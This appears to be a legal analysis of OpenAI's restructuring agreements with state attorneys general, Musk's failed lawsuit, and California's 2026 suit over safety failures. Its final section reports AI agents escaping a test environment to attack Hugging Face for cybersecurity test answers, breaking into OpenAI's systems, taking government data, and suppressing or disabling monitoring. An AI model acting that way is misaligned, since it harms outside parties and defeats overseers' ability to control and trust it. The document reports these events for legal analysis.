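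Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control at OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The Foundation does not need his permission, but the notice gives him time to study the proposal and go to court if he objects.

Paragraph 20 makes those weeks more useful to the attorney general. The notice period starts only when the notice contains all material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review these transactions. The paragraph does not require the Foundation to pay for anyone to examine a new model.

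Paragraph 19's list omits some changes that matter for safety. The safety rule in paragraph 8 is in the company's charter, and amending that part requires the Foundation's approval. But a board that deleted the rule and left the mission's wording alone could argue that it had not changed the mission and so owed Bonta no notice. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority but sets no minimum number of days. Paragraph 19 also doesn't name the surrender of the Class N shares, although that would probably count as a change of control.

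### What a court could order if OpenAI broke the agreement

A court would probably treat the MOU as a binding contract, because the signatories stated that they could bind their parties and Bonta agreed in return not to object. Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both sides accepted that court's jurisdiction, so Bonta would not have to argue over whether a Delaware charity must answer in a California court.

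To enforce the MOU, California's attorney general would have to sue the Foundation, because it and his office are the only parties. OpenAI Group did not exist on October 27, the date on the MOU. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, Delaware approved its certificate of incorporation the next morning. When a term depends on OpenAI Group, a judge could order the Foundation to use its control over the company's board or to enforce its own contracts with the company. That would be slower than an order against OpenAI Group itself.

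The MOU's first 21 paragraphs come under the heading "Representations," followed by the words "It is therefore agreed." Some contain clear promises and others only describe how the new structure works, and the difference affects what Bonta could ask for.

| Term | What the wording amounts to | What a court could probably order |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days' notice (19) | A promise by the Foundation | Give the notice and wait before making the change |
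| Experts' costs (20) | A promise by the Foundation | Pay them |
| One more director on the Foundation's board only (14) | A promise with a deadline | Change the boards |
| Annual public reports (17) | A promise about OpenAI Group | Make the Foundation press the company to publish |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions (8) | A statement about the company's charter | Restore the rule, if Bonta can show that the Foundation agreed to keep it |
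| The SSC can halt releases (11) | A statement of fact, and a promise that the power will continue | Give the power back, but not tell the SSC how to use it |

The MOU has no penalties and no clause on what happens after a default. Damages would be nearly useless, since California loses no money when a report is late or a committee loses its veto. Bonta would want a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised, and judges give such orders more readily when the promise is specific. A judge can determine whether someone sent a notice much more easily than whether governance guidelines are "robust," the word used in paragraph 16.

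OpenAI risks less by breaking its memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California Attorney General Rob Bonta than it would by violating a court order. If Bonta had sued over the recapitalization and settled, a court could have entered the terms as a judgment and punished a breach as contempt. Under the MOU, he would have to win a case before a court could act on a breach. But suing could have taken years, and he might have lost.

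If one of OpenAI's statements turned out to be false, Bonta could in theory challenge the recapitalization itself, because paragraphs 22 and 28 make his agreement not to object depend on accurate and complete information. But a judge would hesitate to unwind the deal now that Microsoft, SoftBank and thousands of employees hold stock, and would probably look for a narrower remedy.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 restate duties that the Foundation's directors already have, such as acting in support of the mission. They may still be useful because they put those duties into a contract that a San Francisco court can enforce. Bonta could argue there that the SSC ignored the mission when it approved a dangerous release, although Delaware law would define the duty.

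Under paragraph 27, neither side can end the MOU alone. This protects it from a future OpenAI board, but a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it without a judge's approval. Bonta keeps all his other powers, including the power to sue OpenAI over later events, because under paragraph 23 the MOU does not affect other litigation, and paragraph 28 reserves all his rights.

### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

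Jennings used a different document, a Statement of No Objection. Her office's published list of commitments matches the core of the MOU, including control over the board, the mission-only rule for safety, the SSC's power to halt releases and the separate directors. The list leaves out the California headquarters, the annual public reports and the regular meetings.

The full Statement covers more than the published list. Not For Private Gain's footnotes match the Statement's paragraphs with the MOU's, including those on public reports, meetings, advance notice, experts' costs and directors' training. The Statement's paragraph 6, on safety decisions, is almost word for word the same as paragraph 8 of California's MOU.

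The two officials can therefore enforce nearly the same terms on different legal grounds. Bonta has a signed agreement, and OpenAI has accepted a court's jurisdiction. Jennings has the stronger claim to supervise the Foundation's directors, because Delaware law governs their duties and nobody disputes that she represents the charity's beneficiaries. According to Obsolete, both made their decisions conditional on OpenAI's compliance and reserved the right to sue. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy" about going to court.

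### Whether the deal served the mission

OpenAI's defense started with the cost of computing. Its lawyers told Bonta that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of a model from two years earlier. Meta and Google planned to spend $65 billion and $75 billion on AI in 2025, and many investors had declined to back OpenAI because they disliked its structure. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI. They compared the new arrangement to Mozilla, a charity that controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

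Not For Private Gain replied that OpenAI's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Its signers, who included the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, compared the original plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control over the Manhattan Project to fund other good causes. They also said the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so helped the mission, but could not put those interests first.

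The coalition had the better argument about control. OpenAI reversed its plan to remove the charity's control, and the recapitalization closed with the charity still choosing the board, so removing that control cannot have been necessary to raise the money.

Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on benefit corporations, joined the coalition in signing its second letter, in May. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the power to fire directors would not protect the mission if the directors had only a balancing duty. The Foundation could replace a board that put profit first, but the new directors would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The coalition asked for a charter that put the mission above every other interest in all decisions. Paragraph 8 grants this for safety and security, where it matters most, but leaves the rest of the business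 under the ordinary balancing duty. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) still called the safety and security provision the most important concession.

The new structure also removed the ceilings on investors' profits. OpenAI has not disclosed how those ceilings worked, so outsiders cannot tell how much the charity gave up. The charity received a stake worth about $130 billion and a warrant, a right to additional shares if a condition is met. OpenAI describes the condition as a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years. Not For Private Gain feared that the warrant could bias the SSC toward releasing models quickly. That is possible, though a 15-year test would not obviously reward a rushed launch, and a serious accident would also hurt the price.

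The charity also gave up its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. Now an independent panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

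Some critics thought no conditions could work. In January 2024, Public Citizen (2024), a consumer group, had asked Bonta to consider seeking the charity's dissolution. After the deal, its co-president, Robert Weissman, called nonprofit control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did remove Altman in November 2023, but it reinstated him after nearly all of the staff supported him, so the episode could also support Weissman's view.

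Lovely thought the attorneys general should have stopped the deal, because legal experts had told him the law required OpenAI to show that the change would advance its mission. But after the May reversal, a lawsuit would have been harder to win. Under *Kirby*, judges defer to a charity's board unless its decision clearly threatens the charity's purpose, and by then the board could say it was keeping control and raising money for the same mission. If Bonta or Jennings had sued and lost, the SSC's veto would have rested on a board resolution that the same board could repeal.

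## Musk v. OpenAI and the charitable-trust claim

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor on August 5, 2024, two months before Jennings opened her review of the restructuring. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the text of a ruling by Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who heard the case. Musk claimed that OpenAI had promised in return to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open, and that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken that promise by turning the charity's work into a business.

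Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Before the trial, though, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor like him may sue to enforce a charitable trust. Courts in Delaware (*Wier*) and Connecticut (*Herzog*) had refused to allow such suits.

### What Musk wanted the court to order

Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, to be paid to a charitable trust, and asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He also wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

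Reports differ on how much Musk sought. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to give up as much as $180 billion. Musk's expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his gifts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). That is about 3,500 times what he gave. OpenAI complained to the judge that Musk had made these demands just before trial and called them a "legal ambush," Fortune (2026) reported.

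Musk would not have received the money himself. The charity would have gained less than the headline figure suggests, because the Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, and any payment by the company would have reduced the value of that stake. Musk still stood to benefit because he owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

None of these remedies dealt with safety tests or model releases. Removing Altman might have changed how OpenAI makes decisions about them, but only if his replacement had different views on those decisions.

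### When a gift creates a charitable trust

In California, a charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a settlor (the person who sets up the trust) who shows an intention to create it. Musk had given money, and research for the public good is a charitable purpose, so the dispute was about what he had intended and made clear when he gave it.

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, its current summary of trust law, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's "general purposes". OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its general work. Musk replied that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source (publish its technology for anyone to use) and remain a nonprofit.

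Judge Gonzalez Rogers left the jury to decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. But she rejected OpenAI's view that a donor must add a condition beyond the charity's existing mission to create a trust. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital already does research.

The comparison is imperfect. A hospital also treats patients and trains doctors, so a gift for research limits how it may use the money. OpenAI had only one mission, so a gift to support that mission would hardly limit it. By the judge's reasoning, almost any large gift to a single-purpose charity might create a trust.

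OpenAI had to use its assets for its charitable purpose whether or not Musk's gifts created a charitable trust. The trust claim offered Musk standing and stricter terms than those in OpenAI's founding documents. Its certificate of incorporation says that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable," which leaves its board much more discretion than the terms Musk alleged.

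Neither of his conditions was about safety. The founders had agreed early on that "safety should be a first-class requirement," but Musk did not present that as a term of his gifts. If he had won on the open-source condition, the result could have worked against OpenAI's safety framework by making it harder to hold back a dangerous model. A developer cannot take back a model it has published, and it has little control over what people do with their copies.

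### The request to stop the restructuring

In late 2024 Musk and his fellow plaintiffs, xAI and Shivon Zilis, asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrict what OpenAI could do until the trial. Zilis had worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board. One of their four requests was to bar OpenAI from taking further steps toward becoming a for-profit enterprise. At a hearing in February 2025 the judge criticized the filings as vague, but added that "something is going to trial in this case," according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

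The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four requests on March 4, 2025, in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that he will probably win, that he will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of fairness and the public interest favor him.

Musk failed at the first step. No contract or gift document set out any terms, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman described his plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world," and Musk answered, "Agree on all." But there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called his chances of winning "a toss-up."

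If a trust did exist, the judge thought everything else favored Musk. Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intention to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in making them wait. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when tax-deductible gifts pay for a nonprofit's conversion into a business. But Musk had led a group of buyers in an offer of $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets a few weeks earlier, and she wrote that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

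Lovely argued in *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* that the order was not the major defeat for Musk that news reports suggested, while *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* disputed that it was a hidden victory. As Lovely said, the judge took the trust claim seriously, since she offered to try it early. But according to Fortune (2025), legal experts still considered it debatable whether a trust existed.

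Gonzalez Rogers had offered a trial in the fall of 2025, but it did not start until April 2026. With no injunction in place, OpenAI closed its recapitalization in October 2025. Musk was then asking a court to undo a finished transaction, which is much harder than stopping one.

In the meantime, the judge narrowed the case. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), issued on May 1, dismissed the claim that the emails amounted to an express contract but kept the claims for an implied contract and a charitable trust. Musk later replaced the implied-contract claim with one for unjust enrichment, which alleges that someone has unfairly kept a benefit at another person's expense. The judge also rejected a friend-of-the-court brief from former OpenAI employees, who are not on California's list of who may sue, because it contained factual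 assertions and did not help with the legal questions.

### Why the judge let a donor sue

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. It argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on January 15, 2026.

Her reasoning on standing depends on a change between two editions of the *Restatement*. The second edition, from 1959, expressly said that a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust. The third, from 2012, lists the settlor among those who can. Traynor had relied on the second edition in *Holt*. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change, and Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts regularly follow the newer edition.

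She also pointed to *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a California appeals court let a donor sue. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and complained that UCLA had not filled it with a qualified person. Under the terms of the gift, the money would go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions. OpenAI said this term made the donor a special case. The judge disagreed because the money would never have returned to the donor, so the donor's interest was much like Musk's.

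The UCLA donor in *L.B. Research* had written conditions and an agreed consequence if the university broke them, whereas Musk relied on emails. The case therefore supports the ruling less firmly than Gonzalez Rogers suggested, and much depends on the newer *Restatement*.

Musk gave much of the money through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a sponsor such as Fidelity or Vanguard, which takes legal ownership of the money and then passes it to charities on the donor's advice. OpenAI also argued that Musk had nothing left to sue over, because he had accepted a tax deduction and given up ownership. The Connecticut Supreme Court had been sympathetic to a similar tax argument in *Herzog*, but Gonzalez Rogers was not. Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so, and she thought a contrary rule would leave many charitable trusts with nobody to enforce them.

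In a footnote to the same ruling that could matter more to AI safety than anything else in the case, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142, California's list of who may sue, does not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. She reasoned that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office there and had allegedly broken its duties there. If other judges follow her, a director of the OpenAI Foundation could sue under the California list and avoid Delaware's less favorable case law.

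A director should not rely on this too heavily. A federal trial judge's view of California law does not bind California courts. The footnote also dealt with a donor's complaint about his gifts, whereas a dispute between a director and her colleagues is more of an internal matter, so Delaware law might still govern it.

### The attorneys general and Musk's suit

Musk and Zilis also tried to sue on OpenAI's behalf over self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a director has a personal financial interest. Only a charity's current insiders and relators may bring such a claim, and the attorney general must be part of the case. Musk and Zilis asked Bonta to join them as a plaintiff. When he did not respond, they named him as a defendant. They also asked him for relator status, but he had not answered when Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025.

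The judge dismissed the claim. Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 and Zilis in 2023, so neither held a position that would let them sue in its name. *Turner* did not give them standing, because Turner was still a director when she sued. Bonta had asked to be removed from Musk's case, and in May the judge found his request moot because the only claim involving him was gone.

The trial therefore went ahead without Bonta, the official with the clearest right to enforce OpenAI's purpose in California. He and Jennings had instead negotiated over the restructuring, and both had agreed not to oppose it three months before the summary-judgment ruling. As *Holt* shows, Musk could still challenge it, but he was now asking a judge to unwind a deal that two regulators had examined for months and chosen to allow.

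### The evidence on what the founders promised

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk took claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment to the jury. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI's leaders break the trust. Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that all sides accepted the judge's proposal for an advisory jury and a separate phase on remedies. The jury would advise on the facts, and the judge would decide the case.

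Musk's strongest documentary evidence came from the fall of 2017, by which time the founders had realized that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. In September he told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and said he would stop funding them until they committed. Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances.

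In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that converting the organization without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt." In an earlier entry, he asked what would take him to $1 billion. At trial, he told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

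Microsoft's emails also helped Musk. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He doubted they had paid for open research so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

OpenAI argued that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped his funding when they refused, and tried to make it part of Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor. Altman testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person."

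In closing arguments, the lawyers treated the case as a question of whom to believe. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) quotes one of OpenAI's lawyers calling Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates." The lawyer exaggerated, because Brockman's notes support Musk's complaint that his cofounders had not been frank with him.

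The founders' reassurances are weaker evidence of a trust, because whether one existed depended on what Musk made clear when he gave the money, and he had given most of it before they reassured him. Just under $10 million, about a quarter of the total, came after he left the board in February 2018. The 2015 emails are closer in time to the gifts, but they look at least as much like founders agreeing on a plan as like a donor setting conditions.

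The jury also heard testimony from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors who took part in the board's removal of Altman in November 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the episode to question Altman's honesty and his commitment to the mission. This part of the trial was the most closely related to how the charity supervises its business, although the jurors did not have to decide whether the board had been right to remove him.

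### Why the claims were late

In California, the time limit for bringing claims like Musk's starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong, or when he has enough information that he should have discovered it. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a cutoff date for each of the three claims, and the dates match the filing dates and time limits in the court's orders.

| Claim | Time limit | Date filed | Late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
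|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 5, 2024 | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 5, 2024 | August 2022 |
| Microsoft's help with the breach | 3 years | November 14, 2024, when Musk added Microsoft to the suit | November 2021 |

Musk had received a lot of information by August 2021:

- In August 2018 Altman sent him the proposed terms for a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply.
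- In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement. Musk asked him to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.
- In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion.
- In September 2020 Musk commented publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." He made his last payment the same month.

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it had gone. Altman wrote to him in March 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit." The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the limit on investors' profits was, or had told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the charity's intellectual property into the business. An OpenAI witness put the limit "north of $250 billion," one of the few figures on the profit limits to become public.

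Musk says he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. That deal let Microsoft collect up to $60 billion, a cap that was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years, so Musk had some reason to call it illusory.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to decide herself whether the suit was late, because the two sides disagreed about what Musk knew. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. On the verdict form, they had to answer the timing question first and skip the other questions on any claim they found late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft, and confirmed this in a written order on May 20.

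The finding seems right. Musk may not have known the size of the profit cap or every asset that had moved, but a donor can have reason to investigate without knowing every detail. Eleven months before the cutoff, he commented publicly that a large company had captured the charity he had funded.

### The attorney general has ten years

Attorney General Bonta would have had much more time to sue, because section 12596 gives the attorney general ten years. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary on March 11, 2019. Counting from that day, a three-year limit ended in March 2022, and the ten-year limit will end in March 2029. Musk sued almost five years and five months after the announcement, so Bonta could have filed the same complaint on the same day as Musk and been on time.

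Bonta's silence on the relator request mattered more than it seemed to in early 2025. If he had approved the request, Musk could have argued that the ten-year limit applied to his own claim as well.

The verdict does not bind Bonta, who was no longer in the case. In theory he could still challenge the 2019 transfer of the charity's intellectual property. He agreed not to oppose the 2025 recapitalization, but the MOU reserves his other rights. But a judge would want to know why he had waited and why he had accepted a new structure built on the old one.

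A long deadline for suing suits claims about money better than claims about safety. If directors sell a charity's assets too cheaply, a court can still make them repay the difference nine years later, but it cannot undo the release of a model that a company put out without a safety test. An attorney general enforcing a safety commitment would need to act within days or weeks, so an extra seven years to sue would not help.

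### What the court never decided

After a suit that lasted almost two years, no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the question a toss-up in March 2025 and left it to the jury in January 2026, but the jury never reached it. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI broke such a trust, or whether Microsoft helped them. They also did not rule on OpenAI's safety commitments, which were not part of either claim.

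Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality." William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, said it was a substantive decision because the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Savitt overstated the verdict, since the jurors found that the claims were late and the verdict form had no question about why. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the verdict more accurately as "a statement about timing, not purpose."

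Musk's claim that the outcome would create "a precedent to loot charities" also seems wrong. An advisory jury's finding about what one donor knew in 2021 is not binding in other cases. Other donors are more likely to cite the judge's rulings on standing, which favored Musk. A large donor to a California charity who has some evidence of conditions on the gift, and who sues promptly, now has a better argument for standing than before Musk sued.

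Musk is also the kind of plaintiff courts worry about when they limit who may enforce a charity's purpose. He ran a competitor, had tried to buy OpenAI's assets and was in a bitter personal feud with its chief executive. He may still have been right about the charity, but a judge in a later case could reasonably point to him when deciding whether to let other donors sue.

### The appeal and the mediation

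Musk promised to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding." Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Musk might do better with a legal argument, for example that the 2023 investment was a separate breach with its own deadline. An appeal would also be risky for other donors, because OpenAI could ask the higher court to reject the ruling on standing.

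Musk could not appeal immediately, because the trial had covered only the first phase of the case. On May 19 he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a final judgment on the trust and unjust-enrichment claims alone, which a federal rule allows when there is no good reason to wait for the rest. As of August 10, 2026, she had not ruled and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is from a separate trade-secrets suit.

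In the second phase, Musk and xAI claim, among other things, that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals and pressure on investors to shut out competitors, and OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about Musk's remaining claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI.

On July 1 the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* quotes her hope for a "just, speedy and inexpensive resolution." If the talks fail, Proctor will help her manage the antitrust claims. The talks are confidential, and he will tell her only whether they took place and whether the parties settled. The mediation covers every claim without a final judgment, which appears to include the charitable-trust claim. Musk could therefore give up his appeal over the charity in exchange for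 better terms in a dispute between two AI companies.

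## California's 2026 lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group

After Musk lost his case in May 2026, Rob Bonta was best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission in a California court. He had the powers of a charity regulator and the memorandum of understanding that the OpenAI Foundation had signed in October 2025. But when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on consumer and nuisance law.

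### The MOU's first year

The MOU gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who does not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. On September 9, 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, who joined Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which a group of campaigners published around the MOU's first anniversary, says the Foundation did "the bare minimum" at the last minute. That seems a little unfair. The appointment came almost seven weeks before the deadline, and the Foundation could have complied by taking an existing director off the company's board. Instead it brought in someone new with expertise in AI safety, as Not For Private Gain had wanted.

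The campaigners make a stronger point about the number of directors the two boards share. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who joined both boards in July. The other two cannot outvote them, but either might be able to sue as a director with no seat on the company's board, if a court lets a Delaware charity's directors use California's list of who may sue.

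The campaigners also describe possible conflicts of interest. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Charity regulators are used to handling self-dealing by directors. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that petitioned Bonta in 2025, has since asked him to revisit the MOU. According to the Economic Security Project, it wants him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its record under the MOU protect against conflicts.

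The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* claims more than the MOU supports on two other points. It says that the MOU requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" the SSC, but the closest term, paragraph 13, only lets the Foundation use OpenAI Group's employees and models. The SSC could have no staff without breaking the agreement. The report also counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the July attack, but the MOU protects the SSC's powers, not the teams inside the company whose work the committee would need.

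The campaigners also complain that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the references to safety from the mission statement in a tax filing, but the MOU ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so the new wording did not change the purpose a court would enforce. The change is still some evidence of how the board sees that purpose, and Bonta could cite it if the directors claimed that safety had always come first.

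It is hard to tell what the SSC did during the year. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, gave the Associated Press a list of the company's responses to the attack, and none was a decision by the committee. The opening paragraphs of Bonta's complaint discuss OpenAI's safeguards at length without mentioning the SSC. The committee may have approved the tests, or nobody may have consulted it. The MOU requires only that the committee have the power to act.

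On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack. The MOU did not require this report, because the annual report on OpenAI's mission does not have to cover safety incidents.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

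Other states reacted first. Fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. The signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* do not include California or Delaware. By August 24, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026).

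Bonta announced his own investigation in September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The regular meetings under the MOU may have helped, since they gave his staff contacts at OpenAI. But on September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

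Paragraph 18 of the MOU already required OpenAI to give the Attorney General's office "timely information" about its operations. He evidently did not get what he wanted that way, and he says the subpoenas did not produce it either. According to the California Department of Justice's complaint, OpenAI answered them with "just a smattering of publicly available information," some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI may also have breached the MOU. But a judge would first have to decide how much information paragraph 18 requires, whereas a subpoena lists what the office wants.

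### What the complaint alleges

Bonta filed the complaint on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 "Does," placeholders for people or companies he may name later.

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments, missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The complaint's introduction does not identify those policies. He could mean OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, or something narrower, such as rules for running a test environment.

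For this claim he doesn't need to show that the policies were binding. He can argue that OpenAI told people it had safeguards, did not follow them, and so misled the public. A court can therefore apply consumer law to a voluntary safety commitment without deciding whether the commitment is part of the company's mission. One drawback is that developers have a reason to promise less, because a company that has said nothing about its safeguards is harder to accuse of misleading the public.

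Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. This claim does not depend on OpenAI's promises. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and anyone online outweighs their benefit to society.

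The most striking allegation is that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, although it told Bonta's office about more than 80, according to Xinhua. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That phrase could mislead people because, as IBTimes UK points out, the 80 are cases that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor.

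Other incidents were clearly not minor. The state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Swarms of agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

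The June incident matters because the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI should have expected the July attack. OpenAI called it "unprecedented," as did Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable," and notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If OpenAI knew in June that its models had broken into government websites, his argument is good. If it found out only afterward, he would have to rely more on OpenAI's failure to monitor its models.

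The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That would seriously hinder enforcement, because regulators depend on what insiders tell them. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it.

### What the state could win

California is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, civil penalties, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the violations.

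The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both the Foundation and OpenAI Group liable for all of them, the total would be:

80 violations × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

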